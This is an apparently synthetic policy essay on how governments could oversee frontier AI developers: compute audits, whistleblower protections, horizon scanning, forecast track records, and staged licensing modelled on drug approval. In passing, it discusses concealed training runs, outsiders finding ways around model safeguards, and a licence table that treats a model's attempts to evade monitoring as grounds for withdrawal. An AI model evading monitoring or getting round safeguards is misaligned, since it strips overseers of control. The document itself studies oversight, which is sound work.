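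Finding a hidden training run requires high assurance, including an account of how all the company's chips have been used. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Running constantly for 90 days, they could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If the auditors can match 95% of that to known work, at most 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations are unexplained, which is too few for a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations. If they can match only 80%, about 1.6 × 10²⁶ are unexplained, which is enough to have trained a frontier model. The auditors also have to know about all the company's chips, including any it rents.

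Very high assurance is meant for cases where auditors suspect the company is actively trying to deceive them. The auditors would inspect sites without warning and take apart hardware samples to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses like verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they considered limited assurance achievable straight away and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI, with moderate assurance as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They thought high assurance might be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year, if people invested heavily and soon, but both dates were very uncertain. Some of the paper's many contributors worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this sort of assessment, so they had an interest in seeing more of it. The levels are no less useful for that, and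 the table is quite clear about what cheaper audits can't do.

METR's six people at Anthropic probably have more access than limited assurance requires. It's hard to be more precise, because an ordinary employee can't necessarily read every message or see every training job, and high assurance would require the authority to examine anything. Secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors seem to be more serious obstacles than expense. The people best able to audit a frontier developer could often work for one. Even an expense of $5 million a year would be 1% of the $500 million in revenue at which most of California's and New York's duties begin.

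### What whistleblowers add

Auditors can examine only what they have permission to see, but employees may know about a project outside an audit's scope or a warning that managers decided not to pass on. Employees can also report problems with the audit itself, such as the company having tidied up its records before the auditors arrived.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside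 the company.

This protection makes it safer to report wrongdoing, but employees' disclosures can't replace regular reports from the company. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer knows that staff started using a new model on Tuesday and that it's somewhat better at coding than the last one. A regulator might want to know this, but nothing has gone wrong, and the engineer would probably break a confidentiality agreement by telling anyone. The law protects reports of danger and violations, which leaves out most of the routine information a regulator needs to understand the company. An engineer on a product team may not be protected at all.

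Officials also can't infer much from silence. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding something serious, and a 40% chance that an employee would come forward if it were. If nobody does, the chance that the company is hiding something falls only to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 6%.

This assumes nobody makes a false report, but the conclusion would be similar if a few people did. Officials should give a lot of weight to a tip from a credible employee and only a little to a lack of tips.

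Warnings can also come out too late. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that concerns among OpenAI's staff about the security of its models had gone unheeded months before the July break-in at Hugging Face. It had seen company emails in which executives pressed for faster testing, according to Duball. The emails help explain what went wrong, but they would have been far more useful to an official in June. For an official to get them then, staff would have had to recognize that what looked like an ordinary dispute over deadlines was a danger worth reporting.

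Brundage and colleagues suggest that, at the highest level of assurance, auditors offer bounties to anyone who discloses stolen models or computing capacity missing from the company's records. An employee who knows about an unlisted cluster may see nothing alarming in it, but a bounty would show them that auditors want the information. The auditors would have to verify each claim, since people might invent some for the money.

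### A promise to wait 14 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). He called this an experiment. If Anthropic had done the same with Mythos Preview, it would have kept the model out of this research for a third of the 42 days between the start of internal use and the model's announcement.

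No outsider could tell from public evidence whether Anthropic was keeping this promise. The 14 days pass before most people know the model exists. A satellite image would show the same data center either way, and testing the model after release wouldn't reveal what staff had done with it months earlier.

Someone inside the company could check this with the right records. They would need to know when staff first got access to the model, which teams used it over the next two weeks, and what those teams were working on. They would also have to decide when the 14 days start, since staff might use an early snapshot before the company considers the model finished, and which uses count. For example, an engineer might ask the model to fix a bug in software that another team uses for training, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

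METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to look into this if their access covers those records and the company lets them publish the answer. An annual audit would be less convenient but could work if Anthropic kept the logs. A whistleblower might expose a blatant violation, such as a manager ordering a research team to start on day three. But whistleblowers alone could never confirm that the company had kept its word, because they come forward only to report wrongdoing.

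A disclosure law would help a little. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under such a rule, Anthropic might have to state when it first used a model for capabilities research. Officials could compare that date with the date staff first got access to the model, and a false answer could have legal consequences. But officials would still need the logs, or someone they trusted who had seen them, to verify either date.

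## Horizon scanning: looking for what is coming

Officials who can't get inside a developer's offices can still search systematically for early signs of what is coming, which is called horizon scanning. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British Government Office for Science contrasts this kind of work with forecasting, which usually projects past trends forward and assumes that the system behind them stays much the same. In a third method, scenario planning, officials write several stories about possible futures and check how well a policy would hold up in each.

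Suppose a research paper describes a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation. A horizon scanner would notice the paper and ask whether it matters. A forecaster would estimate when a frontier developer will use the method. A scenario planner would imagine that everyone uses it and work out how that would affect a law that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

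People use the term "horizon scanning" loosely. In *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies*, Gonzalez-Moral, Mkwashi and colleagues (2026) complain of vague definitions and inconsistent methods. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* adds that the field has no standard guidance on how to report which signals a team selected and how it ranked them. As a result, outsiders often can't tell whether a scan missed something because there was no signal or because the team discarded it.

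### Scanning for new medicines in England

Health services have some of the most developed horizon-scanning systems because they need time to decide whether to pay for new medicines, which can be expensive. In England, the Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University looks for new medicines on behalf of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends what the National Health Service should fund. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, followed 693 of its submissions to NICE.

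Scanners first have to choose their sources, which differ in how much warning they give. According to *IOATLAS*, a guide to medical scanning, patents and very early discoveries usually appear 10 to 20 years before a product reaches the market, animal studies and the first human trials 5 to 10 years before, and later trials 2 to 5 years before. The earliest sources contain the most signals, but those signals are the least predictable because most early ideas never become products.

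Next, staff and software collect the signals in a database. They rely on trial registers, news and meetings with companies, and check what they find against UK PharmaScan, a database that the companies fill in themselves. The NIHR Innovation Observatory's *Horizon Scanning Methods for Identification of New and Repurposed Medicines* (2025) acknowledges that this depends heavily on international rules for registering trials. Scanners can miss a product that has no trial. Makers of low-risk medical devices often don't run trials, so a patent may be one of the few early signs, and some digital products change too quickly for scanners to spot them in time, as *Horizon Scanning Methods for Health Care Technology Innovation Identification* points out.

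The scanners then filter out medicines that are too far from launch or outside NICE's remit. NICE sent 27 topics, or 4%, back for further monitoring, most often because the Observatory had submitted them too early. Khan and colleagues could count these topics, but not any medicines the filter wrongly discarded, because those leave no such record.

The next step is to rank the signals, commonly by multiplying how likely a development is by how much it would matter. This can hide important differences. A 1% chance of a $10 billion loss and a 50% chance of a $200 million loss both have an expected cost of $100 million, but the first may call for an emergency plan and the second for a line in next year's budget. The probabilities are also usually guesses, so two careful teams could rank the same signals quite differently.

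Finally, the result has to reach, in time, somebody who can act on it. During the period Khan and colleagues studied, the Observatory sent NICE a briefing 17 to 20 months before a medicine's expected approval or launch. A standard appraisal takes at least 245 days, and the health service then normally has three months to start paying, so the two steps take at least 11 months. That leaves six to nine months of slack, or less if the appraisal takes longer.

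Even so, about 20% of the topics were suspended or terminated, mostly because the company withdrew its application for approval or didn't send NICE any evidence. The Observatory had no routine way to learn of those decisions in advance. Anyone scanning for new AI models would have the same problem, because developers can change their release plans overnight.

NICE at least expects the briefings and has a procedure for using them. The OECD (2023) argues that such work needs a clear mandate, senior sponsors and a fixed place in policymaking. The Government Office for Science advises teams to involve decision-makers from the start, since just handing them a final report tends to have less effect.

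### How many products the scanners caught

Sweden has run a national horizon-scanning system for new medicines since 2010. Between 2010 and 2015, European regulators dealt with 253 new medicines of the kind it covers, excluding vaccines, generics and some other products, and the Swedish scanners had identified all of them. They chose 71 for an early report, and those choices can be checked against drug sales. The reports typically came out about three months (a median of 87 days) before the medicine was authorized.

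Of the 253 medicines, 21 had sales of more than €4 million in Sweden in their second year on the market. The scanners had written early reports on 16 of them, or 76%. They knew about the other five but skipped them because they had already covered similar medicines. The remaining 55 reports covered medicines that sold less. Some of those reports were still worth writing, because the scanners also consider safety and novelty, and a critical report could have reduced sales.

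Spain's system looks for devices, tests and other technologies that aren't drugs, which makes it a closer comparison with AI. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, 2025) counted 338 technologies that the system identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the main sources, 31% later received a full assessment, and the scanners had spotted all of those three years ahead. The timing is encouraging, but these figures don't show how many important technologies the scanners missed.

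Sweden's accuracy would be less useful in a field where a smaller share of signals matters. Its scanners picked 76% of the big sellers and passed over 76% of the other medicines. About 8% of the medicines were big sellers. Suppose an AI scanner were equally accurate, but only 1% of the signals it examined were important. Out of 1,000 signals, it would flag about 8 of the 10 important ones and 238 of the other 990. A small office would have to investigate nearly 250 signals, of which only about 3% would matter.

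### What can replace a trial register for AI

Developers don't have to put their training runs on a public register, so scanners have to piece together weaker signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New methods and who is working on them | Methods that companies keep secret |
| Benchmark results | What a tested model can do | Models whose scores nobody has published |
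| Job advertisements | A planned project or a new site | Whether the project worked |
| Chip sales | How much computing power a buyer could have | Who rents the chips, and for what |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment | Anything happening on the computers |

The physical signals are the hardest to hide, and they are good evidence that a company is able to train a large model. Suppose satellite images and permits suggest that a data center's computers draw 100 megawatts, and that each chip, with its share of the supporting equipment, accounts for 1.5 kilowatts. The site then has about 67,000 chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, then in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) they could perform

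67,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Most of Epoch AI's power estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. An error of that size would put the total between 3.7 and 7.3 × 10²⁶, so the site could train a model above California's threshold either way. But the total would not show what a new model could do, or whether the chips were used to train one very large model, to train five smaller ones, or to answer customers' questions for the whole 90 days.

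People who study this closely have the same difficulty. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They described their uncertainty as extremely wide, because companies reveal too little about training to rule out a bigger run.

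Scanners can do better by combining signals. If a company has just finished a huge data center, is hiring people to test models for biological risks, and hasn't announced a model for months, an official has a reason to ask what it is training. Such a reason is probably the most useful thing a scan of public sources can produce, provided the official has the power to demand an answer.

### What governments are doing

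Governments already do a lot of horizon scanning. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* reviews 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, covering fields such as quantum technology and bioengineering, as well as the use of AI for scanning. It notes that interpreting early signals remains difficult.

For frontier AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has an advantage over scanners who rely on public sources, because it tests the models. In December 2025 it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of results. By then it had evaluated more than 30 models but had shared its findings mostly with the government and AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. The doubling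 had sped up, and recent models had exceeded AISI's earlier trends, so an official who extended those trends would have underestimated the recent models.

This kind of reporting is much more useful to a regulator than a count of cooling fans. But it depends on developers' cooperation, and UK AISI appears to have lost some early access for a few weeks in the autumn.

The International AI Safety Report draws on a wider group, with an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Shorter updates appear between the main editions, such as the *Second Key Update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management. The report doesn't endorse any policy, which probably makes it easier for so many governments to take part. The 2026 edition describes the dilemma of acting on thin evidence, but it leaves each government to decide what evidence would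 be enough.

### The record of AI forecasts

A scan can suggest that something is coming, but officials also want to know when. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

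The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so officials should probably prefer a panel to any single expert.

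The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. So far, then, officials can't use people's short-term records to decide whose views on the distant future to trust.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might progress towards superintelligence. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a leading coding benchmark by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, but it slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

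A more cautious forecast for the end of 2026 almost came true within weeks. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, and calls this the model's "time horizon". When a survey of AI experts and superforecasters opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About 84% of the increase the median expert expected over eight months had come in 18 days. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February, so part of the progress the experts were forecasting had already happened.

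### Forecasts decades apart

Experts in that survey gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The survey defined this as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

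Six months later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a forecast with far shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

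The two groups used different definitions, and the panel answered before some of the most striking evidence was public. But these differences can hardly explain a two-decade gap. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in earlier surveys of the same panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

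The AI Futures Project itself changed its mind quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

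METR had staff inside Anthropic by then. It's hard to see how anyone could have made the same estimate from satellite images and job advertisements, so better access to companies may improve forecasts more than better methods would. The estimate is still rough, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

A regulator can act before knowing which group is right. Suppose the slower forecast implies a 2% chance that extremely capable AI arrives before 2028, the faster one implies 50%, and being unprepared would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million under the slower forecast and $5 billion under the faster one. Spending $50 million on expert staff and emergency plans is worthwhile either way. A restriction on developers that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only under the faster forecast, so officials could draft it now and bring it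 into force only if an agreed event occurs.

Forecasts can help officials choose that event. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and what would happen to society under several hypothetical conditions. Regulators can use any agreement about what would follow from an event, even among people who disagree about when it will happen.

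Officials must be able to observe the event early enough. Suppose they want new safeguards in place by the time any developer has a model with a time horizon of 40 hours. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. If unreleased models are two months ahead, one may reach 40 hours when the best public model is at 28. If the safeguards also take six months to set up, officials need to start eight months (two doublings) early, when the best public model is at 10 hours. With a doubling time of three months, they would have to start when it is at about 6 hours.

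Time horizons are also an imperfect trigger. Lifland and colleagues noted in August that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for an AI to replace a company's software engineers. Officials could watch several measures, including the share of research work that developers say AI is doing, but they would have to get that figure from the companies.

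## Adaptive licensing: permission that widens as evidence arrives

Regulators who can't predict how a product will behave can let a few people use it first and decide about everyone else later. Adaptive licensing formalizes this by having the regulator grant narrow permission at first, then widen, narrow or withdraw it as evidence arrives. Medicines regulators have discussed the idea for more than a decade and have long used something similar.

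### The proposal for medicines

Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and colleagues argued in *Adaptive licensing* (2012) for widening a drug's license as evidence arrives. They objected that ordinary licensing is binary. An experimental drug officially becomes a proven one on the day of approval, although nobody has learned anything new about it that day.

*From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) explains the alternative. The company and the regulator agree on a plan long before approval. The first licence covers a small group, typically patients with no good treatment, and often rests on smaller trials than usual. While those patients take the drug, the company runs more trials and collects data from health records and patient registries. The regulator reviews the licence at several points and broadens or restricts it. Insurers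 and health services join the planning, since a licence does little for patients if nobody will pay for the drug. Doctors also have to be discouraged from prescribing the drug outside the approved group, to keep the first stage narrow.

Eichler and colleagues think early access should cover slow-moving diseases as well as fast-moving ones. If 10,000 people a year reach the point at which a drug can no longer help them, then during a two-year delay 20,000 people miss their chance to benefit, whether the disease takes six months or 20 years to reach that point.

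They also insist that the expected benefits must exceed the expected risks at every stage. The regulator would accept more uncertainty about both at the start, but fewer patients would take the drug while doctors understood it least, so total harm should fall. That follows only if the company collects the later evidence and the regulator acts on it.

### The European pilot

In March 2014, the EMA began piloting the idea on drugs still in development. According to the EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, the agency received 62 applications and chose 18 for detailed meetings. By the end of the pilot, six had gone on to formal advice from the EMA together with the bodies that assess medicines for health services, and one had received ordinary scientific advice. The EMA told most applicants to develop their drugs in the traditional way.

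The agency considered this a success because regulators, patients and assessment bodies had shown they could agree on a plan. But the pilot ended before any of the drugs reached the market, so it couldn't test whether anyone would carry out such a plan.

Critics focused on the follow-up data. In its final report, the EMA called most companies' plans for using data from everyday care "vague". The German institute IQWiG complained, in a statement carried by Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016), that the EMA hadn't proposed anything better and had withheld details of the cases as trade secrets. Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016) pointed out that the flexible, repeated discussions had been a burden for the EMA and the assessment bodies, even with only 18 drugs at the detailed stage.

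Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016), in *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation*, challenged the assumptions behind the scheme. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in phase 2 trials fail in phase 3, so they put the odds that a drug approved after phase 2 would pass phase 3 at about 50:50. Studies of everyday care after approval often can't resolve that uncertainty. More than a dozen have examined whether the diabetes drug pioglitazone causes bladder cancer, with conflicting results. Follow-up trials can also be slow. The EMA approved the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline in 2014, despite trial data suggesting a fivefold increase in the risk of death, and gave the company until 2022 to report on that risk.

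The 50:50 figure is probably too pessimistic for adaptive licensing as Eichler and colleagues describe it, because regulators would pick the most promising drugs rather than a random sample. The complaint about follow-up is harder to answer, and the United States has more than 30 years of relevant experience.

### The American record

The FDA's accelerated approval program, created in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, is a simple form of adaptive licensing with two stages. A company can first sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

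Patients have gained from accelerated approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a combined 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. Merck says the cancer drug Keytruda reached patients roughly three years sooner.

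*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) tracks 167 cancer drug uses given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn and 20% were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8.

But the FDA sometimes converts an approval even though no later trial has confirmed a benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer uses that had at least five years of follow-up. Only 20 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, such as longer survival or better quality of life, yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. At least nine were therefore converted without a demonstrated benefit. Some converted drugs had only shown tumor shrinkage again. Edward Cliff, who presented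 the study, pointed out that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then has more trouble getting companies to finish trials or withdraw drugs.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a drug can keep its approval after failing a trial. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial of 463 women. A trial of 1,708 women reported in 2019, three years late, and found that 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on a placebo gave birth before 35 weeks, according to RAPS. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the babies were no healthier. An expert panel voted 9–7 for withdrawal that year. The manufacturer fought withdrawal, and Makena kept its approval until April 2023, when the FDA concluded that no level of risk was justified for a drug not shown to work (FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*).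 More than 310,000 women had received it by then, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*.

Withdrawals have become faster. For cancer drugs, Kaltenboeck and colleagues report an average time to withdrawal of 9.5 years for 1992 to 2013 and 3.2 years for 2014 to 2024. The recent average is somewhat too low, because it can't include recent drugs that will be withdrawn many years from now. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. Companies must also report on those trials every 180 days. The first contested withdrawal under the new procedure took seven months, compared with 30 for Makena.

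Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten the time to withdrawal. Among the cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, those later withdrawn had stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years if the trial had begun by the time of approval and 7.3 years if it hadn't. There were only 31 withdrawals, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. Once patients can buy a drug, fewer may volunteer for a trial in which they might get a placebo.

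### What a clean record proves

Staging works because a small group can reveal a common danger before a large group meets it. Suppose *n* people use a product independently and none has a serious problem. If the true rate of problems is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

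(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 300 uses without a problem support an upper bound of 1% on the rate of problems, and 3,000 support 0.1%. The cancer trials that Tibau and colleagues examined had a median of 130 patients. In a trial of that size, a side effect that no patient had could still affect up to 2.3% of later patients.

Suppose a drug will eventually have 100,000 users and seriously harms 1% of them. If everybody starts at once, it harms about 1,000 people. If 300 start first, it harms about three of them, and there is a 95% chance of at least one case before anyone else takes the drug. A drug that harms one user in 1,000 has a 74% chance of harming nobody in that first stage, but a second stage of 3,000 users would probably reveal the harm.

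AI companies can quickly gather the data this method needs. A company can collect 3,000 uses of a model in minutes, and three million uses would support a bound of one in a million. But the method works only if the uses are independent and resemble later ones, and if regulators can tolerate the event occurring while they watch for it.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption that early users resemble later ones. A drug's side effects don't depend on the patient's intentions, but misuse of a model depends on the user's. The first users of a powerful model are usually vetted, which removes the people most likely to misuse it. If 3,000 security engineers use a model for a month and none commits a crime with it, officials have learned almost nothing about what criminals will do when they get access at a later stage.

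The length of a stage also matters, however much the model is used. Suppose outsiders need an average of 30 days to find a way around a model's safeguards, and are equally likely to succeed on any day. A 14-day stage then has only a 37% chance of revealing the weakness, even if it includes a billion harmless conversations. Regulators would do better to make developers pay skilled attackers to try to get around the safeguards during the early stages.

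Correlated failures make the sample smaller than it looks. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, and an organization tends to use it in similar ways each time. If 30 organizations each use a model 100 times, and all 100 uses within an organization go well or badly together, there are only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 10% rather than 0.1%. A flaw that appears only under a rare condition could also affect every copy on the same day.

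Catastrophes are a harder problem. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a billion uses, a company would need three billion uses without one. If the true rate were one in a billion, the company would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster during those uses. Regulators can tolerate that risk when the event is one patient's liver failure, but not when it is a pandemic.

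For the worst dangers, officials would have to rely on warning signs such as near misses, failed safeguards and the results of capability tests. These are surrogate endpoints, like tumor shrinkage, and the record of such endpoints in cancer drugs is a reason to be careful with them. Doctors can at least check later whether patients who took a cancer drug lived longer, but officials could not measure how well near misses predict a catastrophe unless enough catastrophes happened.

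### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A staged licence for AI must also handle a product that changes while people are using it. The FDA already does this for medical devices that contain AI by approving a range of future updates together with the original device, under a predetermined change control plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application, while other changes may still need one. The FDA first finalized its guidance on these plans in 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

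*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* sets out the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it may make, specifies how it will make and test them and what results an update must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for correctly identifying people with the disease and people without it. The developers tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Because the targets stay fixed, a series of small declines can't gradually lower the standard.

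Only 28 (about 17%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 had a plan, and 15 of those were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Some manufacturers may have been waiting for the guidance, so the 2024 share isn't a good measure of current demand. The FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025 (*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*), which suggests that most went on sale without a plan.

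Frontier developers would find such a plan much harder to write. Fibresolve has one job, and its makers know before retraining it what a good result would be. A frontier developer often can't say in advance what the next version of its model will be able to do. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) concluded that even in medicine, large language models (the models behind chatbots) need special methods of evaluation.

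A plan could still work if it limited test results rather than the kinds of change a developer can make. A developer might be allowed to retrain its model in any way, as long as the new version scored below a fixed limit on tests of hacking and biology, and its safeguards resisted attack at least as well as those of the version officials first approved. Any version above the limit would need a new decision. Officials wouldn't have to review every update, but they would miss any danger the tests didn't cover.

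### A staged licence for a frontier model

A licence would have to specify who may use the model, which safeguards must be on, what the developer must monitor, and what evidence would lead officials to widen or withdraw permission. The stages below are illustrative.

| Stage | Users | Safeguards and monitoring | Evidence needed to go further | Grounds for pulling back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Named staff | Full logs; no unsupervised changes to training code | Completed tests for dangerous abilities | Attempts by the model to evade monitoring |
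| Partners | About 50 vetted organizations | Identity checks; quick incident reports | Outside tests; explanations for all incidents | Stolen access, or an attack traced to the model |
| Wider access | Several hundred organizations | Safeguards against misuse; regular checks for it | Safeguards that resist paid attackers for a set period | A reliable way around the safeguards |
| General release | Anyone, through the developer | The same, plus public incident reports | Renewal each year | Serious harm, or a newly found ability |
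| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | None that the developer can enforce | Proof that the model is acceptable without safeguards | No recall possible |

Companies already do something similar voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, widened access to Mythos Preview in steps. It has also reserved some of its models' hacking abilities for vetted users, and OpenAI planned to do the same. A licence could likewise widen access to some abilities faster than to others, so that everyone could use a model for ordinary coding but only approved users could use it to search for flaws in software.

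Anthropic itself chose its partners and when to add more. Under a licence, it would have had to agree with officials in April on the evidence that would justify expanding in June. Without an agreed test, a company under commercial pressure can always find reasons to think that the first stage went well. Officials can already help choose trusted partners under the voluntary federal scheme, but choosing partners doesn't determine what those partners should find out.

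A good record at the partner stage would also be limited evidence that wider release is safe. If none of 200 organizations had a serious incident, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents would be 1.5% per organization, and it would apply only to similar organizations. Partners who use a model to repair their own software can find out whether it damages files or ignores instructions, but not how many members of the public would use it to break into a hospital's computers.

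In the European pilot, most companies arrived with only a vague idea of what data they would collect after approval. An AI regulator should refuse first-stage permission to a developer whose monitoring plan is vague, because that is when the developer most wants the regulator's permission. The regulator would also need enough staff to keep reviewing the same models. The EMA found that hard with 18 drugs, and AI models change far more often.

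Stages would have to be short, for the same reasons as any other review before release. Accelerated approval allows years for a confirmatory trial, but three one-month stages are probably about the longest delay that would be practical for a frontier model.

### When a licence can't be taken back

Withdrawing a licence is useful only if it stops people from using the product. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Once a developer publishes the weights, users have copies that nobody can switch off. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants websites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to have a duty to restrict or suspend harmful ones. That would make copies harder to find, which would stop casual users more than determined ones.

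Officials should therefore require much stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would cause $100 billion of damage, spread evenly over a year. If the developer hosts the model and officials can stop it after a month, the expected loss is about $420 million. If the weights are public, the expected loss is $5 billion. Officials would need to be confident that the chance of harm was about 0.4% for publication to have the same expected loss as hosting. Theft has the same effect as publication, so security should be a condition of every stage.

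Even for a hosted model, pressure not to restrict it would grow each time its permission was expanded. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in children, shows how strong this pressure can be. Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that its confirmatory trial missed its main target, but the FDA still gave it regular approval for children who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who couldn't. Several patients then died of liver failure. When the agency abruptly demanded that the company stop shipping the drug, patients and parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA let shipments resume for those who could still walk. Their campaign is understandable, because they had no good alternative and some had seen improvements that the trial wasn't designed to measure.

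A widely used AI model would have far more defenders, including businesses that had built products on it and perhaps government departments. They would be right that a sudden shutdown does harm. A regulator that expected their opposition might wait for overwhelming evidence, which for some dangers would come too late.

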